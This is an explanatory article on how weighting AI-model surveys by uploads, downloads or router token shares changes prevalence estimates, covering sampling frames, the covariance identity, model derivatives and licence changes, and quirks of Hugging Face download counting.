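# Weighting surveys of AI models by uploads, downloads or usage

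## What does a survey of AI models estimate, and why do weights change the answer?

A survey of AI models estimates the prevalence of a trait, which is the share of models that have it. A trait is any property that a researcher can record for each model, such as its licence, size, country of origin or tendency to refuse requests. Researchers use these estimates in debates about who dominates AI development and how open it is. The estimates depend on whether researchers count every model equally or give more weight to models that people download or use more. For the same list of models, the prevalence of a trait can be 2% under one weighting and 99% under another.

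Developers share models by uploading them to a hub, a site from which other people can download them. The largest is Hugging Face, which had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users when the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, by Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026). Each public model repository on a hub is one upload, whether or not anyone uses it. The models there are open-weight, which means that other people can copy and run their parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training. Many are derivatives, made from another model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), merging it with others, compressing it or converting its file format. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, don't upload them to hubs, and customers can use them only through the developer or a licensed provider.

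Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, because companies host the models and answer requests over the internet. OpenRouter is a router, a service that passes requests from many customers to many models. For each request, it logs the model, the company hosting it and the number of tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a word or part of one. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter carried more than 300 active models from over 60 providers in 2025, including closed models. A model's token share is its fraction of all the tokens that a router records over a stated period.

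### Publishing, fetching and serving

"What share of models has trait X?" can therefore be a question about what developers publish, what people download, or what people use. A survey of what developers publish counts each upload once. A survey of what people download weights each upload by its download count, which the hub calculates from requests for certain files. A survey of what people use weights each model by the number of tokens it processes.

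A model's download count can be a poor measure of how much it is used. Someone can download a model and never run it. A company can also copy a model to its own machines and run a large deployment from that copy while adding only one download to the count, as Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report*.

A share of downloads can easily be mistaken for a share of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used annotators to label 2,875 heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face. Models with disclosed and available training data drew 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 39.8% in 2025. The paper's discussion says that models released without such data now "outnumber" fully open-source ones, which is a claim about how many models were uploaded. The download figures can't establish this, since a few very popular uploads could account for much of the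 shift.

The same paper does compare uploads with downloads for model size. The mean size of newly created models is larger than that of downloaded models, and it is rising faster. The paper concludes that developers are scaling up faster than most users can follow. This is plausible, but some of the gap may arise because a year's downloads include models from earlier years, when models were smaller.

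### Populations and frames

Any survey result describes a particular set of models. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames*, a set of guidelines for official surveys, distinguishes the target population, the units about which someone wants information, from the frame, the list or device that gives access to units. The two rarely match. A frame can omit units that belong in it, list a unit twice, misclassify units or retain dead ones. A hub's list of repositories, used as a frame for all AI models, has all of these faults: it lacks closed models, holds many copies of the same model, carries some wrong labels and includes dead uploads that almost nobody but the author has downloaded.

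The sampling frame alone can decide a result. Models on a hub are open-weight by construction, so the prevalence of open-weight models there is 100% under any weighting. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models handled about one-third of tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025.

Changing the target population can change the answer even when the data stay the same. Over the year to November 2025, Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13.0% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens, and open-weight models from elsewhere averaged 13.7%. The Chinese models' share was therefore about 13% of all tokens but roughly half of open-weight tokens. A headline about "China's share" could refer to either figure unless it states the population.

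Researchers also use narrower frames on purpose. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models that they selected themselves, leaving out image generators and embedding models (which turn text into numbers for search and similar tasks). They chose this frame because small, specialised models can dominate download figures while having little effect on technical progress. Longpre and colleagues instead dropped every upload with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million uploads held 97.6% of all downloads, so the frame is nearly complete for studying what people download but omits more than half of what they publish.

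### The weighted prevalence

All three questions use the same formula:

P = Σ w(i)x(i) / Σ w(i)

Here i stands for each model in the frame, and Σ means "add up over all models". The value x(i) is 1 if model i has the trait and 0 if it does not, and the weight w(i) sets how much model i counts. The weighted prevalence, P, is the total weight of the models with the trait divided by the total weight of all models. If every weight is 1, P is the fraction of models with the trait.

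Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves P unchanged, so P has no unit. This is convenient, but it can make a share of downloads easy to confuse with a share of tokens, because both are reported as percentages.

Different weights can give very different results. Suppose a frame holds 100 uploads, and only two, A and B, have the trait.

| Upload | Has the trait | Downloads | Recorded tokens |
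|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 900,000 | 0 |
| B | yes | 90,000 | 100 billion |
| C | no | 10,000 | 900 billion |
| The other 97 | no | 0 | 0 |

The prevalence is 2% by uploads, or 2 out of 100. It is 99% by downloads, because A and B have 990,000 of the 1,000,000 downloads. It is 10% by tokens, because B contributes 100 billion of the 1,000 billion tokens and A contributes none. All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 2% figure measures what developers publish, and the 10% figure measures what the recorded services deliver.

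### Why the answers differ

The size of the gap follows from a short piece of algebra. Write p for the unweighted prevalence, which is the mean of x over all models in the frame. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the number of models turns both sums into means:

P = mean(wx) / mean(w)

Now subtract p, which is the same thing as mean(x), and put everything over one denominator:

P − p = [mean(wx) − mean(w) × mean(x)] / mean(w)

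The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of w and x, a measure of whether the two tend to be high together. Hence:

P − p = Cov(w, x) / mean(w)

In the example, the mean number of downloads is 10,000. The mean of wx is 9,900, and subtracting 10,000 × 0.02 leaves a covariance of 9,700. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.97, the difference between the unweighted 2% and the download-weighted 99%. When the weights are tokens, the covariance is 0.8 billion and the mean weight is 10 billion, so the difference is 0.08.

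For a trait that a model either has or lacks, the weighted share P equals the unweighted share p multiplied by the average weight of the models with the trait and divided by the average weight of all models. A and B average 495,000 downloads, 49.5 times the average of 10,000 for the whole frame, so weighting by downloads raises the share from 2% to 99%. They average five times as many tokens as the whole frame, so weighting by tokens raises it from 2% to 10%.

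Weighting therefore changes the result only where the trait is correlated with use, and this has to be checked for each trait. Suppose a researcher records a different trait in the same frame, one that only C has. Its prevalence is 1% by uploads, 1% by downloads and 90% by tokens. Download weights leave the result unchanged because C has exactly the average number of downloads, which makes the covariance zero, even though the same weights moved the earlier trait from 2% to 99%.

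Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a general form of this identity, which he describes as a trivial variation on a 1954 result by Hartley and Ross. His version splits the covariance into parts. When every unit in the population is on record, it reduces to:

P − p = r × CV(w) × SD(x)

The first factor, r, is the correlation between weight and trait. CV(w) is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so it measures how unequal they are. SD(x) is the standard deviation of the trait, which is largest when half the models have it. In the invented example, CV(w) is about 9 and SD(x) is 0.14 for both downloads and tokens, so the difference between 99% and 10% comes entirely from r, which is about 0.77 for downloads and 0.064 for tokens.

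The split also shows that ignoring weights is risky even when they correlate only weakly with a trait. If half the models in a frame had the trait and the weights were as unequal as these, a correlation of 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible, would shift the prevalence by more than 22 percentage points.

Meng studies error in large datasets, where the weight is 1 for people whose answers are recorded and 0 for everyone else. The analyst wants the average for the whole population, so any gap between that and the weighted average is an error. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, he estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, raw answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400.

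In surveys of models, the 2% and 99% figures answer different questions, so the gap between them is not a mistake of this kind. But Meng's problem still arises whenever a sampling frame omits models, because omitting a model gives it a weight of zero. If a router carries few models with some trait for reasons unrelated to demand, its token shares will understate that trait in the wider population, and collecting more tokens from the same router won't correct the error.

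The identity is exact only for the recorded values. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) object to an application of Meng's framework to COVID-19 surveys partly because it makes no allowance for measurement error. They also note that it serves only to estimate a population value at one point, which is just one use of surveys. In a survey of models, both w and x can be wrong. Longpre and colleagues found size data in the metadata of only 23.6% of models, and raised coverage to 98% by estimating missing sizes from file sizes. Errors in those estimates would affect the estimated prevalence of "models above 10 billion parameters" under any set of weights.

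### What counts as one model

The researcher has to decide what i stands for before computing any of these sums. It could be a repository or a model family, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, which has 66 models by Lambert and Brand's count. It could also be a base model and all its derivatives, or a hosted service, meaning one model as one company runs it.

If 48 of the 97 unused uploads in the example are compressed copies of C, counting each base model and its derivatives as one unit leaves 52 units and raises the prevalence by count from 2% to 3.8%. The download and token figures don't change, because the copies have no downloads or tokens. If instead B is a fine-tuned version of C, and the researcher credits all of B's use to C, which lacks the trait, prevalence falls from 99% to 90% by downloads and from 10% to zero by tokens.

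Whether this merging makes sense depends on the trait. Crediting C seems right if the trait is the country where the base model was trained, since fine-tuning does not alter that. But fine-tuning may have changed a model's tendency to refuse requests, in which case merging B into C would erase what the survey was meant to measure.

Longpre and colleagues consider it valid to credit downloads either by repository or by base model, and use the base model for some of their analyses. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models into more efficient formats (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) drew over 22% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025. Counting by base model instead of by repository moves those downloads from the repackagers to the developers who trained the originals.

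Token data raise a similar problem, because several companies may host the same open-weight model. A researcher studying licence or origin can add up the tokens across hosts, since those traits stay the same. But the model's behaviour can differ between hosts, because one may compress the model and another may place a filter in front of it. For a trait like refusal, it is therefore safer to treat each hosted service as a separate unit, if the published data identify the host as well as the model.

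## What does a count of all uploaded models describe?

A count that gives every upload the same weight describes what developers have put on a hub and left there. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, listed every public model on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026 and found 2,669,500. The analyst firm theCUBE Research put the total at 2.96 million by August. Most of these models are recent. The first million took more than 1,000 days after tracking began in March 2022, and the second million took 335, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025). Of the models Wu and colleagues listed, 27% were less than six months old.

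### What is on the list

Hugging Face sorts derivatives into four types: fine-tunes, merges, adapters and quantizations. An adapter is a small set of changes that works only alongside its base model, and a quantization stores the parameters at lower precision so the model needs less memory. Since May 2026, visitors have been able to hide all four types and see only base models, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026).

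One release can lead to many uploads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 language model. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, and 13 of those were quantizations. The other 128 all descend from two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes. An unweighted survey counts IBM's original and each of the 146 derivatives equally.

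Some uploads contain no model. Wu and colleagues noticed that repositories without model files tend to be small, so they discarded everything below 300 MiB (about 315 million bytes). This removed half of the models created before September 2025, probably including many that work. For example, the user prajjwal1 is among the hub's 50 most downloaded publishers because of two language models with only 4 million and 29 million parameters, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025). At four bytes per parameter, the larger one needs 116 million bytes, well below the cutoff.

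Developers also upload tests, spam and projects they later abandon. The hub's metadata has no reliable label for these, so researchers usually use low download counts to identify them.

### How long is the tail?

Longpre and colleagues set a 200-download threshold, partly to exclude models that few people other than the developer use. As of August 2025, it removed 55% of uploads but only 2.4% of downloads. The paper gives two different download totals for the hub, which imply that the removed models averaged roughly 40 to 50 downloads each.

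A model below the threshold may still be in use. A speech model for a small language could have 150 downloads and still reach most of the people it was made for. In its spring report on open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) notes that specialised communities often keep reusing models with modest download counts.

The tail has a large effect on an unweighted estimate and almost none on a download-weighted one. Write H for the prevalence of a trait among the models above the threshold and T for its prevalence among the rest. For the hub as a whole:

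Prevalence by uploads = 0.45 H + 0.55 T

Prevalence by downloads = 0.976 H + 0.024 T

A researcher who studies only the models above the threshold learns H but not T, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. That leaves the prevalence by uploads uncertain by 55 percentage points and the prevalence by downloads by 2.4 points.

theCUBE Research reports a much higher share of models with few downloads, with 85.6% having fewer than 200 lifetime downloads in August 2026. The hub's growth can't explain the difference. Even if all of the roughly 1.08 million models added over the year had stayed below 200 downloads, the share would have reached only 71%. The new figure also implies that about 426,000 models had 200 or more downloads, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier, even though a model's lifetime downloads can't fall.

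The two figures may come from different records. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs. The public download count covers only requests for certain files, so it could miss some repositories that people download. It seems safe to say that more than half of uploads have fewer than 200 downloads, but not to give a more exact share.

Recent uploads make any threshold harder to interpret, because a week-old model has had little time to reach 200 downloads. This may matter less than it seems, because Hugging Face reports that engagement with a model lasts about six weeks on average. Most models uploaded several months ago have therefore probably had most of the attention they will get.

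At the other end of the distribution, a few models account for most downloads. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 249 models out of 714,018 drew 80% of them. Other counts give a similar picture:

| Date | Uploads on the hub or in the dataset | Most downloaded group | Share of downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 714,018 | 249 models (0.035%) | 80% | Bhandari and colleagues |
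| August 2025 | 1.88 million | 2,875 models (0.15%) | 49.6% | Longpre and colleagues |
| October 2025 | 2.13 million | 1,000 models (0.05%) | 77.9% | *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* |
| August 2026 | 2.96 million | about 44,000 models (1.5%) | 99.2% | theCUBE Research |

These rows don't form a trend, because the researchers counted downloads differently. Longpre and colleagues allow each user one download of a model per day, which may be why their figure is the lowest. Their 2,875 models are those that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face's spring report gives the same 49.6% as the share of "the top 200 most downloaded models", which looks like a misreading of that weekly ranking.

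Even the most successful publishers get few of their downloads from most of their models. On 1 October 2025, 50 companies, universities, individuals and other groups owned 72,423 models, or 3.4% of the hub, and drew 80.2% of its downloads. According to the analysis of these publishers, 97.1% of their downloads went to models among the hub's 1,000 most downloaded. Their other models, more than 71,000 of them, shared the remaining 2.9%.

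Researchers can also lose the tail by filtering on likes, which users give by clicking a button on a model's page. After removing recent and small repositories, Wu and colleagues had 967,002 models. They then required at least two likes, which left 66,909. This was reasonable, since they wanted to compare popular models with unpopular ones and couldn't rank the huge number with zero or one like. But it means that even their "unpopular" models were liked by at least two people. They find that popular models have longer documentation and more code examples, but the comparison covers only 2.5% of the hub. A download threshold would also have kept a different set of models, because the rank correlation between likes and downloads was only 0.36 even among the models that remained.

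### What do derivatives inherit?

Laufer and colleagues use the whole list, including the tail, to study how traits pass from a model to its derivatives. They downloaded the metadata of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, then requested each model's card, the page where its developer describes it. A fine-tune's metadata can include a tag that names its parent, and other kinds of derivatives can have similar tags. They drew an arrow from parent to child for every such tag and treated the connected models as a family.

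For each pair, they measured how much a trait had changed:

m = 1 − (number of values that parent and child share) / (number of different values across both)

If the parent lists languages A, B and C and the child lists B, C and D, they share two of the four languages, so m is 0.5. A model has only one licence, so for licences m is 0 if the parent's and child's match and 1 if they don't. The mutation rate is the average of m over all pairs.

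Parent and child models had different licences in 15% of 320,065 pairs. Laufer and colleagues then searched for the ordering of the 20 most common licences in which the most changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The best ordering accounted for 84% of the changes. That is far above half, the minimum for a best ordering, since any ordering that accounts for less than half can be reversed to account for more. Licences that restrict use, such as those for Google's Gemma and several of Meta's Llama models, mostly come early in the ordering. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 tend to come later, as do "copyleft" licences, which require derivatives to carry the same terms.

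Some of these licence changes may break the parent model's terms. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, yet fine-tunes of Gemma models often carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Developers may also pick a familiar licence without reading the parent's, and the metadata doesn't record their reasons.

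In an unweighted count, Apache 2.0 and MIT make up more than 60% of the licences that developers report on the hub. Some of those licences come from people who relabelled another developer's model, so the figure overstates how often the developers of base models choose permissive terms.

Fine-tunes also list fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording indicates automatic generation. Careless documentation could explain some of the apparent loss of languages, because a fine-tune of a multilingual model may still handle French even if its developer lists only English.

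Equal weights are right for this kind of question because each pair records a developer's choice to keep or change a trait, and later downloads don't affect that choice. If Laufer and colleagues had weighted each pair by the child's downloads, they would have measured which licence changes reach users, and a few popular derivatives would have dominated the result.

Giving every pair of base model and fine-tune the same weight makes large families count more than small ones. Suppose one base model has 980 fine-tunes, of which 98 change the licence, and 20 other base models have one fine-tune each, of which 10 change it. The mutation rate over all pairs is 108 out of 1,000, so a fine-tune picked at random has a 10.8% chance of having changed the licence. Averaging the rates of the 21 base models instead gives 48%, because each base model then counts equally, however many fine-tunes it has.

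Real families are about this unequal in size. Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of fine-tunes. A few large families therefore probably drive the 15% mutation rate for licences.

The problem is worse for comparisons between siblings (fine-tunes of the same parent). Laufer and colleagues find that siblings have more similar metadata than parents and children do, and infer that fine-tuning pushes models in a common direction. They sampled from all pairs of siblings, so a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs, while a parent with two contributes one. If a few developers used the same script to produce hundreds of fine-tunes with near-identical metadata, those uploads could account for much of the similarity.

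### Where the list misleads

Copies are hard to remove. Wu and colleagues deleted nine entries with repeated names, but checking names can't find identical parameters uploaded under different names. Converted files add many more near-copies. *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of an August report by Hugging Face, cites 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team uploaded 54 of them. Counting each conversion separately makes sense in a study of what volunteers do on the hub, but it inflates the number of distinct models.

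Estimates of the size of the whole Qwen family differ by a factor of almost three:

- In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.
- In August, it counted 151,448, according to Constellation Research.
- Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that month, as reported in Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*.

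The choice matters for any trait that a model inherits from its base model. For example, if a survey records whether each model descends from a Chinese one, Qwen derivatives alone add about 5 percentage points to the unweighted prevalence using Hugging Face's August figure, or 10 using Alibaba's.

Spam can inflate the same counts. Anyone with an account can use a script to upload hundreds of trivial variants of a popular model, and each counts as one derivative. This is a problem for Lambert and Brand, who use derivatives alongside downloads to track which models developers build on. A burst of similar uploads from one account suggests spam, but it could also come from a research group publishing the results of a large experiment.

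Many derivatives name no parent, and Laufer and colleagues can follow only the relationships that developers record. At most 17% of uploads can appear as children in their 320,065 licence pairs. They find that models without recorded relatives are much more likely to lack a model card. The pairs therefore overrepresent developers who document their work, and those developers may also be more careful to keep the parent's licence. If so, the true rate of licence changes is above 15%.

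A recorded parent can also be useless. For one adapter listed in August 2026, the recorded base model is a folder in a local cache, which nobody else can look up. Bhandari and colleagues search model names as well as tags to find fine-tunes, but say they may still miss some because labels are inconsistent. Hugging Face's filter for base models presumably has the same weakness, and would show an unlabelled fine-tune as an original. A smaller problem is that every model from before 2 March 2022 carries that date, so researchers can't use the date field to study how early families grew.

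A list of public models leaves out any that were deleted before the list was collected. Two counts allow a rough estimate of how many disappear. Hugging Face hosted 2,126,833 models on 1 October 2025. In February 2026, Wu and colleagues found only 1,935,844 that dated from before September 2025. The difference of about 191,000 consists of models created in September and older ones that had left the public list by February. Wu and colleagues' data contain about 122,000 models for each month from September to February. If September was typical, about 70,000 older models, or roughly 3.5%, disappeared in five months. The estimate would be lower if there was a burst of uploads in September.

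The effect of these deletions depends on who made them. When developers delete their test uploads, the list becomes a better record of serious work. But if Hugging Face removes models that break its rules, a survey of harmful traits will miss some relevant cases. Researchers can avoid this by saving the list at regular intervals and keeping the entries that later disappear.

### Should dead uploads count?

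The case against counting every upload equally is strongest when a survey is about what people encounter, because the count would mostly describe models with almost no users. If 10,000 people each upload a fine-tune that nobody else runs, the traits of those fine-tunes become more common in the count, but what users encounter doesn't change.

Even unpopular uploads are good evidence of which base models developers choose to modify, which licences they attach and how much they document. Removing these uploads would bias the results towards the habits of successful developers. A researcher who wants to know whether good documentation helps a model succeed also needs failed models for comparison.

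An unused model also remains available. If a developer uploads a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, anyone can download it, even if nobody has done so yet. A low download count makes the model harder to find, because visitors can sort by downloads or likes, but this offers little reassurance to someone worried about access.

But prevalence is a poor measure of this kind of availability. One working copy is enough to make a model available, and a thousand more add little. If developers published many unrelated models, the share of uploads with the trait could fall from 2% to 1%, yet everyone who wanted the dangerous model could still get it. A researcher concerned with access should ask whether any such model exists, how capable it is and how easily people can find it.

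## What does a Hugging Face download count record?

A download count records how many requests Hugging Face's servers receive for certain files in a model's repository. Automated software sends many of these requests when nobody is using the model, and even heavy use can add nothing to the count. Researchers use the count as a weight because it seems to show which models people want.

### The counting rule

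Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts only requests for designated "query files" as downloads. It does this because developers often split a large model's parameters across many files and may offer the same model in several formats. If the hub counted every file, one download could add dozens to the total. The company counts requests on its own servers and requires no extra information from the user.

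The default query file is config.json, and the hub also looks for config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml. These short files hold a model's settings. Many programs read config.json before they load the parameters, so a request for it often means a program is about to load the model.

The hub counts two kinds of web request. A GET request retrieves a file, and a HEAD request retrieves only information about the file, such as its size. A program can use a HEAD request to check whether a saved copy is up to date. A computer can therefore add to a model's count without receiving any part of the model. Read literally, the rule also counts a program twice if it sends both requests for the same file.

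Each software library (reusable code for loading and running models) can have its own rule instead of the default. For Nvidia's NeMo library, the hub counts requests for any file whose name ends in ".nemo". Anyone can propose a rule for another library, because the code that defines these rules is public.

A GGUF file usually contains a complete model, so the hub counts each file downloaded. If a repository offers the same model as 12 GGUF files, each compressed to a different degree, someone who downloads one file adds 1 to the count, while someone who copies the whole repository adds 12. Hugging Face acknowledges this double counting but says that most people download a single file.

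Hugging Face applies a special filter when counting downloads of models for Diffusers, its library for image generators and similar models. It counts requests for model_index.json, which covers people who load the model through the library. It also counts requests for parameter files in the repository's top folder, which people download by hand for use in other programs. It ignores parameter files in subfolders because the library fetches those as part of the same download.

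A reply in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a June thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes the same basic rule. Lambert and Brand define a download more loosely, as any request to the part of the site that serves model files. Under their definition, fetching a model split into 30 files would add at least 30 downloads, whereas the hub counts only the requests for query files.

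Hugging Face removes some repetition from its dataset counts by treating everything that one IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) downloads from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Ten requests from one address within a minute therefore add only one download to a dataset's count, whereas ten requests for a model's config.json add ten. Until September 2024, Hugging Face counted dataset downloads by a different method, which excluded its own automated tests on the code-hosting site GitHub. It doesn't mention such an exclusion in its description of the rule for models.

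### Downloads by automated software

Software developers usually run automated tests when someone proposes a change to their code. If the software runs AI models, some of those tests need a model. The best-documented case is vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Longpre and colleagues point out that its tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta that people hardly use.

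They don't estimate how many downloads this causes, but the number could be large. vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day (Luu 2026, *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*). If each change led to 100 requests for OPT-125M's query file, a figure invented for illustration, the tests would have added about 192,000 downloads that month.

Tests often run on temporary machines, which a cloud service creates for one job and then deletes. Each new machine starts without a saved copy of the model and has to request it again. The same happens when a company adds temporary servers to handle a busy period. Those downloads do reflect use, but their number depends on how often the company replaces its servers.

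The download count for *tiny-random-OPTForCausalLM*, which belongs to Hugging Face's internal testing organisation, is clearer evidence of test traffic. It is a miniature model with random parameters, so it can't produce meaningful text. It still had 316,506 monthly downloads in September 2025, and no likes. Almost all of these downloads must have come from tests or other automated software.

Some projects have started to avoid the hub in their tests. Tests for DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, sometimes failed because the hub rejected requests as too frequent. *Avoid HF Hub access in CPU unit test setup* describes removing live access to the hub from part of DeepSpeed's test setup. Some of the requests were for lists of models, which don't count as downloads. But if many projects made similar changes, the download counts of popular test models would fall even if their use stayed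 the same.

Hugging Face's own services have also added to the counts. In an older forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model showed 11 downloads when its owner had only viewed its page. The respondent confirmed that Hugging Face's hosted service increased the count when it loaded a model, and promised to look into excluding those requests. More recently, Hugging Face reported tens of millions of requests from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, but didn't say how many were for query files.

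Repeated requests probably account for most of Hugging Face's public download total. That total was 45.4 billion on 1 October 2025, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. Longpre and colleagues, who count at most one download of a model per user per day, found 2.2 billion up to August.

### Which models gain most?

Lambert and Brand argue that automated requests inflate the counts of small models in particular. A developer who only wants to check that a program can load a model has good reason to choose a small one, since it downloads quickly and runs on a cheap machine. Lambert and Brand suggest that the effect may be stronger for models with unusual architectures. A program's tests may need at least one model of each architecture, and a small model can stand in for the others that share it. Luu counts more than 1,000 architectures that vLLM supports,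 so such tests could give many little-used models a steady flow of downloads.

Small models dominate the download figures. Among models of known size from the 50 most downloaded publishers, those with fewer than a billion parameters drew 92.5% of downloads, and those with fewer than 100 million drew 40.2%, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. But these figures don't measure how much download counts are inflated, because small models also have many real uses. Companies use them to search documents and classify text or images, and they cost little to run.

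The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 led the hub's monthly ranking in July 2026 with 255.4 million downloads, according to *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026). That is about 99 per second, or 14 a month for each of the hub's roughly 18 million users. Nearly all of these requests must be automated, but some may come from machines running search tools that people use every day.

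Researchers disagree about what such numbers mean. Longpre and colleagues find that raw counts are disproportionately high for models from before 2023, and they blame outdated software that keeps loading these models without any meaningful use. The analysis of the 50 most downloaded publishers assumes instead that heavily downloaded models are the ones people use in practice. The OPT-125M case supports Longpre and colleagues, but it is the only example they give, and a company may keep an old model because it still works well. The public count can't settle the question because it doesn't distinguish a download for a test from one for a working search tool.

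The effect on a survey depends on which models the automated requests favour. Let s be the share of downloads that involve no real use, A the prevalence of a trait among those downloads, and U its prevalence among the rest. The prevalence that a researcher calculates from the public counts is:

P = (1 − s)U + sA

Subtracting U gives the error:

P − U = s(A − U)

Suppose tests make up 40% of downloads, and 95% of test downloads are of models with fewer than a billion parameters, compared with 60% of other downloads. The public counts would then give these small models a 74% share, overstating their share of non-test downloads by 14 percentage points. The error would be zero, however many tests there were, if small models had the same share of test downloads as of other downloads.

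Tests can affect results even for a trait that seems unrelated to model size, such as country of origin. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six competing organisations combined, according to Lambert and Brand. Some of Qwen's lead, and therefore some of China's, could come from tests, though Lambert and Brand don't estimate how much.

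### Use that the count misses

The count can miss downloads when people fetch a model without requesting its query file. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer reported that the hub didn't count people who copied the model's repository with Git or fetched the model through Hugging Face's own Python library. The developer then added a dummy config.yaml, and the hub counted requests for that file.

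Even a repository with a standard query file can show zero downloads. In another thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a developer described two models whose counts had stayed at zero since their upload in July, even though both had a config.json. Hugging Face's support team helped find the cause, and the counts appeared once the developer removed the tag "colpali", the name of a family of document-search models. The tag had probably made the hub look for a different query file. A researcher who took a count of zero to mean that a model was unused would have wrongly excluded both.

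A more common problem is continued use of a saved copy. Some companies keep their own copies, and Lambert and Brand note that cloud services may store models for their customers. Users can also set vLLM to run without contacting the hub, according to a reply in *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*. But if a program checks its saved config.json with a HEAD request every time it starts, each start adds a download. Two companies that use a model equally can therefore add very different numbers of downloads because of one setting.

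People can also download models from other sites, such as ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Hugging Face isn't accessible in China, so its counts omit many of the people who use Chinese models there. This matters for surveys of where models come from.

An invented example shows how far downloads and use can diverge. Suppose a test suite loads model A 200 times a day on temporary machines, adding one download and asking one question each time. A company downloads model B once and uses its copy to answer a million questions a day. After 30 days, the totals are:

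| | Model A (test suite) | Model B (company) |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 6,000 | 1 |
| Questions answered | 6,000 | 30,000,000 |
| Share of the two models' downloads | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| Share of the two models' answers | 0.02% | 99.98% |

In the second month, model B has no downloads, although the company uses it as much as before. Applying the hub's rule for datasets might not help much. If the test suite spreads its 200 loads evenly over the day, they are 7.2 minutes apart, so each still counts as a separate download.

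If the company instead ran model B on 100 temporary servers and replaced them all every day, it would add 3,000 downloads a month while answering the same number of questions.

### Thirty-day and all-time counters

Hugging Face keeps two download counts for each model, one for the last 30 days and one for all downloads since its release. Researchers who collect data with automated tools get the 30-day count unless they request the all-time one.

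Weighting by all-time downloads favours older models, which have had longer to accumulate them. Weighting by downloads over the past 30 days better reflects current demand, but it misses a surge that ended two months ago and gives too little weight to a model that came out last week.

A 30-day count can fall simply because older downloads drop out of the period. An all-time count should never fall, but some did in June 2026. A developer who recorded the counters every day reported these examples in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*:

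| Model | All-time downloads, 8 June 2026 | All-time downloads, 13 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue the company was working on, but didn't give a cause. The company may have removed automated requests from the totals, or the counter may have had a fault. The revisions were probably larger than the table shows, because people must also have downloaded the models during those five days.

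The hub reduced some counts by a larger percentage than others, which changed download-weighted results. Qwen3.5-4B had 1.76 times as many downloads as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8 June and 1.67 times as many on 13 June. Revisions of this size are far too small to explain the gap between theCUBE Research's figures for rarely downloaded models and those of Longpre and colleagues.

Revisions cause more trouble for researchers who estimate new downloads from changes in the all-time count. Lambert and Brand use this method for data from August 2025 onward. Their figures end in March 2026, before these falls, but a later series could show negative downloads. One reply in the forum thread recommends recording any fall as a revision and leaving that day's downloads blank. This catches only revisions larger than that day's new downloads. If a model gained 300,000 downloads on a day when the hub removed 200,000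 old ones, the researcher would see an ordinary increase of 100,000.

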